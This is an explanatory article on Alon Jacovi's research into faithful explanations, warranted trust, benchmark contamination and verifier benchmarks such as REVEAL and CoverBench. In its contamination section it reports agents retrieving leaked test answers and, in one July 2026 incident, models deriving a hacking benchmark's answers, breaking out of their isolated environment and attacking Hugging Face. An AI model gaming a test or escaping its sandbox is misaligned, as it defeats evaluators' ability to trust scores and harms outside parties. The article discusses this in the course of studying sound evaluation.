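# Alon Jacovi's move from interpretability research to evaluating language models

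## Faithful explanations and warranted trust: the work of 2020 to 2022

Alon Jacovi is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He did his early work at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, much of it with Yoav Goldberg, and by January 2025 his papers listed Google Research as his affiliation. He first became known for work on what makes an explanation of a machine learning model's decision faithful to the model, and on when people have good reason to trust a model. Since 2023, most of his papers have dealt with how to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

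According to the computer science bibliography dblp, Jacovi's first paper on interpreting neural networks appeared in 2018, followed by the faithfulness paper with Goldberg in 2020 and a four-author paper on trust in 2021. Studies of how people read explanations came out in 2022 and 2023. In May 2023, Jacovi, Goldberg and two others published a paper on keeping test data out of training data. Two benchmarks for automatic checkers, REVEAL and CoverBench, followed in 2024. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answer keeps to a document, came out in January 2025.

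Jacovi's move changed the balance of his work between explanation and evaluation. Already in 2020, Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg published *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, which presents a test set for catching models that take shortcuts when identifying relations in a sentence, such as who works for whom. Jacovi continued to publish papers on explanation in 2023. In the same month as FACTS Grounding, he also co-authored ConSim, a method for testing explanations that uses language models in place of human readers. Goldberg also co-authored the contamination paper, so the turn towards evaluation began with at least one of the same collaborators.

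Jacovi does not seem to have publicly explained why he made this change. His website has a short comment on each paper but stops at 2021, and there is no known thesis, talk or interview in which he discusses the change. Any explanation is therefore an interpretation of his papers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

By 2020 researchers had many ways of explaining what a neural network had done with a text. One popular method, the heat map, colours each word according to how much it supposedly contributed to the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised the field for confusing two qualities of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

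An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning, or the reverse. For example, a system might have an extra component that writes a justification for every decision. If that component was trained on justifications written by people, its output will sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects what the model did. A judge using a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend could then mistake a persuasive explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

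Jacovi and Goldberg argued that explanations can help people make better decisions even when they don't reflect how the model reached its output. Their invented example is a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they go along with the model more often when it is right, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the output. They admit the example is extreme, but the effect needs only some correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right.

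From this they drew rules for measuring faithfulness. A test should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, since people cannot see the model's process, which is why they need the explanation. It should also not rely on gold labels, the correct answers that people supply for test items. A method should explain a wrong prediction as faithfully as a right one, and a test that relies on correct answers tends to measure what people think the model should have done. They were also suspicious of models advertised as interpretable by design. Attention weights, the numbers inside a network that control how strongly it draws on each word, had that reputation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on it.

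What is left to test with? Jacovi and Goldberg went through the existing tests and found three assumptions underneath them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then not jump when a trivial change to the input leaves the decision alone.
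- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. One can then delete the words that a heat map marks as important and check whether the output changes.

They presented these as the field's working assumptions and left their validity to be examined later. The first seems doubtful, since two pupils can get the same correct answer to a sum by different methods.

Tests of this kind are much better at refuting faithfulness than at confirming it, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it. A counterexample will always exist, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so it must differ from the model's actual process on some inputs. Every method therefore fails a yes-or-no standard, and publishing one more failure teaches little. Jacovi and Goldberg called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers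 to judge faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment analysis of film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not another. They left how to measure the degree as a challenge to the field.

Even a faithful heat map can mislead its reader. Earlier studies had found that a word's length distorts how important it seems to people, and in a 2023 user study Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found that the colouring of neighbouring words has a distorting effect too.

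### Risk and contracts

Researchers often justified work on explanations by saying that it would increase users' trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović, Tim Miller and Goldberg pointed out that hardly anyone had defined trust in a machine. They based their own definition on the sociology of trust between people.

Jacovi and colleagues began their account of trust with risk. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model can lose money if the score is wrong. For trust to exist, the officer must see that outcome as undesirable and as possible but not certain. Someone who already knows the answer or has nothing to lose is not trusting the model. They argue that many experiments therefore don't measure trust, including those that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. They checked seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for explanation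 methods, for whether the task takes a person real effort and whether a mistake has bad consequences, and found that only two or three passed.

They next defined what the user trusts the model to do as a contract, a specific behaviour that the user expects the model to maintain, such as being correct, protecting private data or not discriminating by race. They hold that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, and that talking about trust means little until someone specifies which one. A user may reasonably trust a model under one contract and distrust it under another. Context also matters, because a medical classifier can do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on patients with rarer features.

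For the contract of correctness, Jacovi and colleagues conclude, surprisingly, that trust depends on being able to tell a model's right cases from its wrong ones, not on a high average score. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes yes-or-no decisions on equal numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants, and is right nine times in ten for the salaried and one time in ten for the self-employed. Overall, it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. But an officer who knows the model's accuracy for each group can follow it for salaried applicants and go against it for the self-employed.

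A user who knows only that a model scored 90 per cent on a benchmark cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.

### When trust is warranted

A model is trustworthy to a contract, in their terms, if it is capable of maintaining it. Trust is an attitude of the user, and people sometimes trust models that do not deserve it or ignore models that do. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by asking whether changing the model's ability to maintain the contract would change the user's trust.

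Their example is a polished interface. A company with a large budget tends to build both a good model and a polished interface. If a user trusts the model's predictions because of the interface, that trust is unwarranted, because it would remain even if the model were made worse. This is true even if the model is excellent and never fails the user. Likewise, distrust is warranted when the model's incapacity causes it, and a developer should welcome warranted distrust because it lets people get some use out of a flawed system.

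The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, damage or improve the model, and then measure trust again. The amount of change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues described methods for checking this as underdeveloped and asked for more work on them.

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) adopted the causal definition as part of their own account of trust, but noticed that a causal link does not determine how much trust is appropriate. A doctor whose confidence was always thirty points above a system's accuracy would pass the experiment, because the confidence would fall whenever the accuracy fell, but the doctor would still trust the system far too much. This seems correct, and it means that warranted trust can guide how people use a model only if it also requires some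 match between the level of trust and the model's ability.

Ferrario and Loi also questioned what the user in the correctness example is trusting. Learning where a model fails makes the user and the model together more reliable, but not the model itself. On their account, trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring, so a doctor who uses explanations to catch suspicious outputs is monitoring the AI rather than trusting it. They conclude that explanations may support a patient's trust in a doctor who works with AI, but not the doctor's own trust in the AI. Most of this is compatible with the useful part of the original claim, which is that a model is safer when its user knows where it goes wrong.

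Under the causal definition, the invented highlighter from the 2020 paper can produce warranted trust even though its explanations are unfaithful, a connection neither paper draws. Suppose a user learns to follow the model when the highlights look sensible. If the model is made worse, the highlighter will highlight punctuation marks more often, and the user will trust the model less. The user's trust therefore passes the causal test. So warranted trust in a model's correctness requires a signal that changes with the model's ability, not a faithful explanation, and a test score can also be such a signal.

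### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

Jacovi and colleagues distinguished two routes to warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, much like trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user has to understand how the model really reached its output and find that this matches what good reasoning on the task should look like. A layman can easily follow a small decision tree for a specialist problem, but gains no intrinsic trust from it because he has no idea what a good decision would look like. The user's expectations can be modest, such as "the number of commas should not affect the decision", provided the user believes them and they bear on the contract.

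Faithfulness matters most on this route, because a user given a plausible but unfaithful explanation is comparing good reasoning with reasoning the model never used.

Extrinsic trust comes from the model's observed behaviour, as when someone trusts a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with strict examinations. Because such trust rests on the record or the examinations, Jacovi and colleagues write that extrinsic trust "is, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". It is warranted only if both the model and the evaluation are trustworthy. They set a very high standard for the evaluation, since only a model capable of maintaining the contract should be able to pass.

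They name three sources of such evidence. An expert can vouch for the model. The developer can watch how it performs in real use, which gives the most realistic cases but little control over which contract they test. Someone can also build a test set, a collection of examples with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues saw an advantage in test sets, which people usually treat as a poor substitute for real use because the examples rarely match what users will bring. Whoever builds a test set can aim it at one contract. For example, two large and convincing collections of examples about people of different races can show whether a model performs equally well on both, which general accuracy would not reveal.

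A sound evaluation with data then has to meet three conditions:

1. The data represents what it comes from: the labels are correct, and the examples are representative for the contract at the time of collection.
2. The world the data describes has hardly drifted since.
3. The metric captures the contract, so that a good result implies the capability and a bad result implies its absence.

The 2020 challenge set for relation extraction shows how the first condition can fail. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg tested four leading models trained on TACRED, a standard dataset for the task, and found that they had learned shallow heuristics that failed on the challenge sentences. Models that treated the task as answering questions did worse on TACRED but significantly better on the challenge set, so anyone choosing by TACRED score would have picked the wrong system for those sentences. The three researchers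 attributed the problem to how people had collected and annotated the data.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Fairness has several formal measures, such as equal treatment of similar individuals and equal error rates between groups. Each captures a different part of what people mean by fairness, and no model can satisfy all of them. A model that meets one measure therefore fulfils a narrower contract than the word "fair" implies.

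The list does not include the case of a model that has already seen the test answers during training. That case could fall under the third condition, since a model that has memorised the answers can score well without having the capability. But the score would still mislead even if the data were representative and up to date and the metric well chosen. This was less of a worry in 2021 than it became once developers trained models on much of the public web.

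The authors accept that an evaluation can meet the conditions to varying degrees, and that it is valid to the extent that it does. This is sensible, but it is in some tension with their demand that only a capable model should be able to pass, since no finite test can guarantee that.

### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Some philosophers object to describing AI in terms of trust at all. I can rely on a stool to hold my weight, they say, but it has not betrayed me if it breaks. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) lays out their argument that something can be trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill, or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, the argument goes, so it is a mistake to call them either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert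 group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". Others have proposed speaking of reliable AI instead.

Jacovi and colleagues had answered this objection in 2021. They argued that people treat AI systems as if they had intentions, so "reliance" fails to describe the relation. This explains why a user might feel let down by a chatbot and not by a stool, but it does less to justify the word "trustworthy", which describes the machine and not the user's feelings about it. They agree that the machine has no real intent, and they use that fact to define warranted trust. An honest and capable friend may still fail you because of a cold, which makes blame hard to assign. Since a machine has only its capabilities, one can define warranted trust in it by what causes the trust, without considering motives.

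Zanotti and colleagues instead treat trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both arise where someone is vulnerable. For AI, the additional requirements are fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy. The contracts in the 2021 paper can already include these, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Someone who sides with Metzinger could also replace "trust" with "reliance" throughout and lose very little, since they would still need to ask which contract is involved, what caused the confidence and whether the evaluation was sound.

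### Language models as stand-in readers

The trust paper mentions simulatability, a way to check whether users can anticipate a model by showing them explanations and asking them to predict what the model will do. Jacovi and colleagues thought it useful but dangerous to rely on alone, since people can predict a model well for reasons unrelated to its ability. It is also expensive because it requires many human participants.

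In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced human participants with language models. They studied explanations that translate a classifier's internal activity into concepts, each shown as a handful of typical words. The language model receives a description of the task, some examples of the classifier's decisions and the explanations. It then guesses the classifier's decisions on new texts without explanations, and its accuracy is the score. Using GPT-4o-mini, they ran 24,560 settings for about seven dollars, a scale and price that no study with people could approach. A method called non-negative matrix factorisation came first overall, while two others, PCA and SVD, ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings. The researchers say there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

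When the reader could see the real class names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini just did the classification itself. So they replaced the names with labels like "Class_0", and then the explanations helped.

In September 2026 ConSim's first author returned to the method with a team that did not include Jacovi. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) broadly reproduced the rankings and then tested how much the readers were using the explanations. The team had picked the test items so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a reader that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers who had seen only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, which means they reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its decisions.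 Adding explanations changed the scores little. This suggests that the explanations contributed little to the readers' predictions, though, as the team acknowledges, it does not prove that the readers ignored them.

Hiding the class names had its own flaw. The team added a dummy explanation that gives only the name of the predicted class, such as the concept "surgeon" for "Class_0". It contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real method. In the terms of the 2021 work, the metric no longer captured the contract, because a high score could mean that an explanation was informative about the classifier or only that it revealed the hidden labels. The models that the team used as readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might use explanations better, but they might also guess better without them.

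## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims: contaminated test data and long inputs

In the ConSim experiments, an explanation could score well just by revealing a hidden label. Similarly, a language model can score well on a benchmark if its training data included the test items or their answers. This is called data contamination, and it means the score no longer shows whether the model has the ability being tested. It happens because developers train models on text that programs called crawlers collect from the web, where researchers publish many of their test sets.

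Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's items without having seen them, but one item in five leaked into its training data and it has memorised those answers. It gets all of the leaked 20 per cent right and 60 per cent of the other 80, so it scores 20 + 48 = 68 per cent. An uncontaminated model that can solve 65 per cent ranks below it. Subtracting eight points from every contaminated model's score would not fix the ranking, because the same leak would add only two points to the score of a model that can solve 90 per cent.

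The inflated score still depends partly on ability. If the model could solve only half of the items, it would score 60 instead of 68. Trust based on the score would therefore pass the causal test from the 2021 trust paper but would be too high. Ferrario and Loi found this gap in the paper's definition. If every item had leaked, the score would be 100 regardless of the model's ability, and trust based on it would be unwarranted. Jacovi's work on contamination does not connect it to the definition of trust.

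### How test items reach a model

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways test data can get into a model's training data. One is web crawling, which can contaminate a test even if the test file was never online. If researchers build a sentiment test from Amazon reviews, a crawler may already have collected each review along with its star rating, which is the answer.

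The other route is through APIs, which researchers use to send questions to closed models that companies run on their own machines. The company may keep the questions and train its next model on them, so testing one model can spoil the test for later ones. Balloccu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that evaluation is itself a source of contamination.

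Outsiders can't check what data a closed model was trained on, and even when the training data is open, the check is unreliable. A search for exact matches misses reworded test items, while looser matching takes a lot of computation and catches only certain kinds of change. Jacovi and colleagues therefore count test data as compromised if a crawler could have reached it or the owner of an API could have trained on it. A model trained on a contaminated model's outputs, or one that reuses its weights, also counts as contaminated. Finally, they assume that everyone involved sincerely wants reliable tests, and that developers spoil them because of limited resources or conflicting business interests, not to cheat.

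### Three strategies

Their first strategy is to encrypt test data "with a public key" before uploading it. The key here is an ordinary password that researchers publish beside the encrypted file, not the public half of a cryptographic key pair. A password-protected zip archive is enough. Crawlers that gather text in bulk will not open it, so the test items stay out of the training data, but a developer who wants to cheat can still open it with the published password.

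They pair the password with a licence that forbids distributing altered versions, hoping to stop people from reposting the decrypted file. They admit that decryption may not legally count as altering the data, so the licence is mostly a request. The advice to encrypt test sets has had some influence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, lists encryption among the practices that earn full marks on contamination.

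The second strategy is to refuse to test closed models until their owners let researchers exclude test data from training. This protects the data and puts pressure on the companies, but it leaves researchers without results for some of the most widely used models. As a stopgap, Jacovi and colleagues suggest using inexpensive questions only once, or turning questions into templates and changing the names or numbers for each round of testing. The refusal can easily fail, since one colleague who hasn't heard of it can send the whole test set to a company, and only the company could notice.

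The third recommendation is to avoid test items whose solutions are already online. This applies to more than star ratings, because even when people wrote the answers by hand, an item's source web page may contain hints that the model has memorized. Jacovi and colleagues ask benchmark builders to publish the text surrounding each item on that page so that others can check it, and to drop items whose answers it reveals.

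Some benchmarks keep their answers secret by using a leaderboard, a website that accepts a model's answers and returns only a score. Jacovi and colleagues object that the questions are still public, so a developer might collect them and have staff label them without realising that they belong to a test. Leaderboards also usually don't protect development sets, the practice items that researchers use while building a model. They cost money to run, and their hosts tend to abandon them. If people must grade the answers, the host may have to pay for all the grading. Researchers can also bypass leaderboards. In a sample of five datasets with leaderboards, an average of 4.2 models per dataset had reported results on the development set without submitting to the leaderboard.

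The objection about public questions does not apply if the questions are also secret, as in the private part of FACTS Grounding. But someone still has to run the tests and keep the questions from companies that might train on them.

### Collecting the evidence

Jacovi and colleagues also suggested a shared database of contamination cases. In 2024 Jacovi and Goldberg helped to organise CONDA, a workshop on contamination that set one up. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) summarises the database as 566 entries over 91 contaminated sources from 23 contributors. The report's details instead give 42 contaminated sources, meaning models or collections of training text, and 91 datasets. They also list 432 entries reporting contamination and 144 reporting none, a total of 576, not 566.

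Some contributors searched training text for copies of test items, while others prompted models to see whether they could reproduce the items. Sainz and colleagues warn that these different methods make the entries hard to compare. A test set with one leaked item also counted the same as one that had leaked entirely. GPT-3 had 24 reported test sets and GPT-4 had 16, but contributors chose what to submit, so the numbers do not show which model had worse contamination. The database did establish that contamination affected standard tests such as MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions.

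### Five kinds of contamination

By 2026 it was clear that a model could get test answers in ways the 2023 strategies did not cover. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to which remedies fail against it. Keeping a test set entirely private prevents only direct contamination.

| Type | How the answer reaches the model | Reach of the 2023 advice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contains the test item, perhaps reworded or translated | All three strategies help |
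| Derivative | The training data contains the documents from which someone wrote the item | Checking the surrounding web text catches some cases |
| Temporal | The training data includes the outcome that the item asks the model to predict | None of the three; fresh questions help until the next model |
| Distributional | The training data contains so many similar items that the model can skip the intended reasoning | None of the three; templates help |
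| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Encryption hinders a simple web search |

Angulo and colleagues list the encryption, the licence and avoiding published solutions only as protection against direct contamination. The rest of the last column is interpretation.

Derivative contamination is a serious problem in expert fields. If doctors build a private genetics test from published case reports, a model's training data may include those reports, and keeping the test private won't prevent this. Distributional contamination is harder to separate from ordinary learning, since students also learn a skill by practising on similar problems. Angulo and colleagues recommend changing details that should not matter, such as names in a word problem, and reporting how much the score drops.

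Jacovi and colleagues assume sincere actors, deliberately leaving out people who cheat. They admit that this assumption can also fail for hired annotators who secretly paste test items into ChatGPT. They do not consider that the model itself might retrieve the answers. Models in 2026 often work as agents that search the web and run programs. An agent that comes across an encrypted test set could read the password beside it and decrypt the file.

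Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents found leaked answers on the web while taking six medical benchmarks. Their main agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the items in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another benchmark. Once the main agent had retrieved a leaked answer, it was right more than 95 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 per cent. That maximum comes from a set of only 149 questions, so a few items are enough to produce it, and their comparison depends on the leaked questions being about as hard as the others.

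Agents can also get answers without finding them on the web. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models worked out within hours how the benchmark generated its answers. OpenAI later said this was possible from the benchmark's published code. The models also broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets. Investigators did not establish whether this changed any reported score. No researcher or developer had to be dishonest for it to happen. Angulo and colleagues conclude that whoever publishes a score must report the controls on that run, because the benchmark's builders cannot vouch for a run in advance.

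They also tested whether outsiders could apply their categories. Two coders read 41 documents, including benchmark papers and the reports companies publish with new models, and recorded whether each one addressed the five types and three other aspects of the evaluation. The main analysis covered 29 documents and measured the coders' agreement using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.21, which is weak.

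The low kappa scores are partly due to how kappa corrects for chance agreement. For derivative and distributional contamination, the coders agreed on 79 per cent of documents, but kappa was 0 because they nearly always recorded that the document did not address the subject, and chance alone would produce that much agreement. For acquired contamination, the coders really did disagree. They agreed on only 55 per cent of documents, and more than half of their disputes were about whether the category applied at all. The five types are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way of scoring other people's reports.

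### Long inputs

A test with clean data can still measure the wrong thing. By 2024 some models could take in a million tokens (pieces of words), and researchers compared them on "long-context" benchmarks. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, objected that this label groups very different tasks together just because their inputs are long. For example, a model that can find one fact in a long report may be unable to summarise it. In the terms of the 2021 trust paper, a benchmark score may not measure whether a model can fulfil its contract, meaning what users trust it to do.

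They proposed describing tasks on two axes, scope and dispersion. Scope is the smallest amount of information needed to solve the task. Dispersion, which the conference version of the paper calls diffusion, is how hard that information is to find. It is higher when the wording obscures the information, when irrelevant text separates its parts, and when the document states it in fewer places.

The paper's example is the Wikipedia article on New York City. Asking for the city's population is low in both scope and dispersion. Asking how many syllables the article contains requires the whole text, so the scope is large, but dispersion is low because there is nothing to search for. Asking whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy raises dispersion because the answer depends on at least two separate passages. Asking what makes the city prominent in the world is high in both.

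One popular test, called needle in a haystack, plants a sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. Suppose the text is a novel and the planted sentence names a pizza topping. The model needs only that sentence, which stands out from the story. If the question is instead which character ends up owing the most money, the model has to recognise debts mentioned in passing, add them up across the whole book and notice when someone repays one. Doubling the book's length gives the model more text to search in both cases, but for the debt question it probably also adds more debts to track.

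Goldman and colleagues reviewed existing benchmarks and found that most were demanding on no more than one axis. The tasks with the largest scope were artificial and their inputs were easy to search, as in finding the most common words in a list. They admit that they placed tasks on the axes by subjective judgement and gave no exact way to measure either axis.

Yang (2024), in *Retrieval or Holistic Understanding?*, made an early attempt to measure how much text a question requires, by showing models random excerpts and estimating how long an excerpt they needed to answer. Across 44 tasks, the share of questions that mainly required finding a short passage ranged from 0 to 67 per cent. Yang also set aside questions that the models could answer without any of the text, possibly because they had memorised it. Contamination can therefore make a test of long inputs measure memory instead.

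In October 2026, Qin, Barker and colleagues tested the axes on a larger scale in *Beyond Context Length*. They collected 6,550 questions on real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, dropped those that a model could answer without the document, and located the evidence for each answer. They defined scope as the share of the document that the evidence takes up, and dispersion as the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. If a 100,000-token report has two 500-token passages of evidence, its scope is 1 per cent. If 49,000 of the other 99,000 tokens lie between those passages, its dispersion is about one half. They also added reasoning depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

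Qin and colleagues found that scores for the four models they tested, taken together, fell as each property increased. For each property, they compared questions a quarter of the way up its range within each task with questions three quarters of the way up, holding the other properties fixed. The predicted score fell by 2.1 percentage points for scope, 1.6 for reasoning depth and 1.1 for dispersion, compared with 1.7 for length. Longer documents also lowered scores more when the evidence was widely spread.

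This supports the idea that length is not the only source of difficulty, but the effects are small, and one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did better with larger scope. Scope and dispersion also tended to rise together (correlation 0.55), so in practice they are less independent than Goldman and colleagues proposed. The study is observational, so something else about the harder questions could explain part of the result.

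It also tests a narrower idea of dispersion than the one in the 2024 paper. It measures only where the evidence is, so a single obscurely worded passage has a dispersion of zero. Its comparisons were within tasks, while Goldman and colleagues were mostly concerned with differences between tasks. Qin and colleagues left out artificial texts and tasks that mainly ask for a single fact, which excludes the planted-sentence test. The evidence for a typical question took up only 0.66 per cent of the document, so the study provides little evidence about questions that require a whole book.

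## Checking reasoning steps and complex claims

A model must combine evidence in steps when a question depends on several facts, and readers cannot tell from the final answer alone whether those steps were sound. Language models often write out the steps before they answer, in what is called a reasoning chain or chain of thought. Suppose someone asks whether a spider has more legs than an ant, and the model writes, "A spider has ten legs. An ant has six. Ten is more than six, so yes." The answer is right, but the first step is wrong because a spider has eight legs.

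We can ask three separate questions about such a chain: whether the final answer is right, whether each step is true and follows from the earlier ones, and whether the model really reached its answer that way. Faithfulness concerns only the third. The spider chain contains a false step, but it is faithful if the model did compare ten with six. If the model had written "eight", every step would be right, but the chain would still be unfaithful if the model had simply remembered that spiders have more legs and put in the numbers afterwards.

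Jacovi's two benchmarks from 2024 test verifiers, which are models or methods that check whether a claim or a reasoning step is correct. Developers use verifiers to grade language models and sometimes to train them, so a verifier's mistakes can spread to other systems.

### REVEAL

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) built REVEAL to compare verifiers on questions that need general knowledge. They took the questions from four datasets. Some required unstated background knowledge, some combined two facts from Wikipedia, and others were about sport or asked for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models, Flan-PaLM-540B, GPT-3 and the smaller Flan-UL2-20B, wrote the reasoning chains.

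Five people then labelled each chain, from a pool of 13 annotators. They judged three main properties of a step:

- **Relevance:** whether the step helps to answer the question. An irrelevant step does not make the chain wrong.
- **Attribution:** if the step states a fact, whether a given Wikipedia paragraph fully supports it, partly supports it, contradicts it or does none of these.
- **Logical correctness:** if the step draws an inference, whether it follows from the question and the earlier steps.

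Annotators judged facts and logic in separate tasks. In one example, a chain of reasoning gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the figures. For each factual step, a search system fetched three paragraphs, and annotators read them until one fully supported or contradicted the step.

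A chain is correct only if every factual step has full support and every inference is valid. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a four-step chain would be entirely right only 66 per cent of the time. The main dataset has 1,002 chains, with 3,360 steps in total, answering 704 questions. Only 200 of the chains were fully correct. A step without full support appeared in 77.3 per cent of chains, and an invalid inference in 18.5 per cent.

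The low number of correct chains is partly due to the search system. The researchers examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. In most of those cases the paragraph was relevant, but confirming the step took further knowledge or reasoning. "Unsupported" therefore means that the paragraphs the annotators saw did not confirm the step, which may well be true.

### How well verifiers did

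The researchers scored verifiers with macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the verifier is right when it assigns the label) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained to tell whether one text follows from another, scored 88.4 at deciding whether a paragraph fully supported a step, ahead of much larger models and the best result on that task. When it also had to distinguish contradictions from missing evidence, its score fell to 55.0, while the best model, PaLM 2, scored 70.7. On logical correctness, the T5 model scored 47.3 and PaLM 2 scored 77.6. The general language models tended to accept inferences as valid. They did even worse at identifying whether a step stated a fact or drew an inference, with a best score of 64.1,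 but that task does not test whether the step is correct.

Verifiers also judged whole chains better when they checked each step separately. PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it judged the whole chain at once, and 76.4 when it checked each step and rejected the chain if any step failed. GPT-3 improved from 35.6 to 71.9.

The examples in a prompt can change a language model's score, so Jacovi and colleagues averaged each model's results over five sets of examples. Jacovi and several of the same colleagues had dealt with this kind of noise in a 2023 study of language models that use tools such as search engines. The study found that strong baselines without tools often did about as well.

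Newer verifiers do somewhat better at deciding whether a passage supports a step. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 93.7 on REVEAL for GPT-5. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compares its own system with the six highest-ranked systems on a public leaderboard that includes 1,710 REVEAL items. On those items, all seven had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims) between 88.6 and 91.6. These gains are modest because the T5 model was already good at this task in 2024. Neither paper shows whether verifiers have improved at checking logic or detecting contradictions, because both reduce REVEAL's labels to supported and unsupported.

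Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues re-examined 100 REVEAL items and set aside ten as ambiguous. But verifiers still accept too many unsupported claims. Across the leaderboard's 11 datasets, two commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted about 89 per cent of supported claims but caught only about 67 per cent of unsupported ones.

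In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) offer the closest test of how newer models check individual steps. They gave ten models questions and the documents or premises needed to answer them, then had people label 2,044 steps from 437 of the resulting reasoning chains. A step passes if the given text supports it or it follows logically from that text. They call this "context faithfulness" and distinguish it from "process faithfulness", which is what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness in 2020.

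Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.5 at spotting bad steps and GPT-5.4 scored 78.5. Gemini did a little better on deduction questions than on those that combine facts from several passages, while GPT-5.4 did worse on deduction, so verifiers no longer all do worse on logic. Of the reasoning chains with at least one bad step, 49.5 per cent reached the right answer. The rate may differ for ordinary chains, because Pham and colleagues chose ones on which three automatic judges had disagreed.

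### CoverBench

The evidence paragraphs in REVEAL average about 100 words, but checking a claim against a company's accounts or a contract can mean reading far more text and doing a calculation. *CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) contains 733 of these harder claims, each paired with a text that the verifier must judge as supporting the claim or not. The texts average 3,500 tokens. The material comes from nine existing datasets and covers finance, law, biomedicine, statistics and Wikipedia, often with tables.

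Four of the datasets already had true and false claims. The other five had questions with correct answers, which the researchers rewrote as statements, so "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris" would become "The capital of France is Paris". For false claims, they gave the questions to three language models and used their wrong answers. For example, if a model misread a table and put a company's growth at 8 per cent instead of 12, the false claim would be that the company grew by 8 per cent. Such claims are probably harder to catch than random errors because a model has already made the mistake.

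This produced about 7,000 claims, and the researchers wanted to keep the hardest. They showed two models the claims without the accompanying texts and looked for claims that both got wrong. They withheld the texts because some of the claims that models get wrong even with the text would be mislabelled. A model can judge a claim correctly without its text only by luck, by picking up on a cue in the wording, or by remembering the item from its training data. Selecting claims this way also reduced the risk of data contamination, though the researchers say they cannot rule it out. They also favoured claims on which the two models disagreed.

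They then checked ten claims from each dataset by hand and dropped two further datasets they had planned to use. One had too many wrong labels, and the other, REVEAL, had become too easy in the conversion. The datasets they kept had at most one wrong label among the ten checked.

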